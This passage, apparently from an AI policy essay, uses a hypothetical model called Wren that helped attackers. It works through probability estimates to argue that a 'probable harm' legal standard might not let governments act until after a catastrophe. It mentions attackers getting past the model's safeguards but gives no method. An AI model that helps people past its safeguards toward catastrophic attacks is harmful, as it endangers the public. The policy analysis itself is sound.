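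Once an attack has been traced to Wren, nobody has to guess whether someone would try one, get past the safeguards and do damage. Investigators would still need the company's logs to see which steps Wren performed and whether the attackers could have managed without it. The attack also doesn't make a catastrophe probable, because $40 million is far below $1 billion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

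A catastrophic attack might raise the estimate enough to meet the standard of probable harm. Suppose the analysts had given their pessimistic case a 10% chance of being right, their middle case 80% and their optimistic case 10%. The weighted average chance that Wren causes a catastrophe in a given year is then about 7%, mostly because of the pessimistic case. Now suppose that within six months Wren makes a billion-dollar attack possible. Such an attack is about 49 times as likely in the pessimistic case as in the middle one, so the analysts should now think the pessimistic case is probably right. Their estimate for the following year rises to about 52%, just enough to meet the standard. It rises only to about 24% if they use the trial's upper limit on uplift, which reduces the pessimistic case from 60% to 32%. A law that required probable harm might therefore not let the government act even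 after the first catastrophe.
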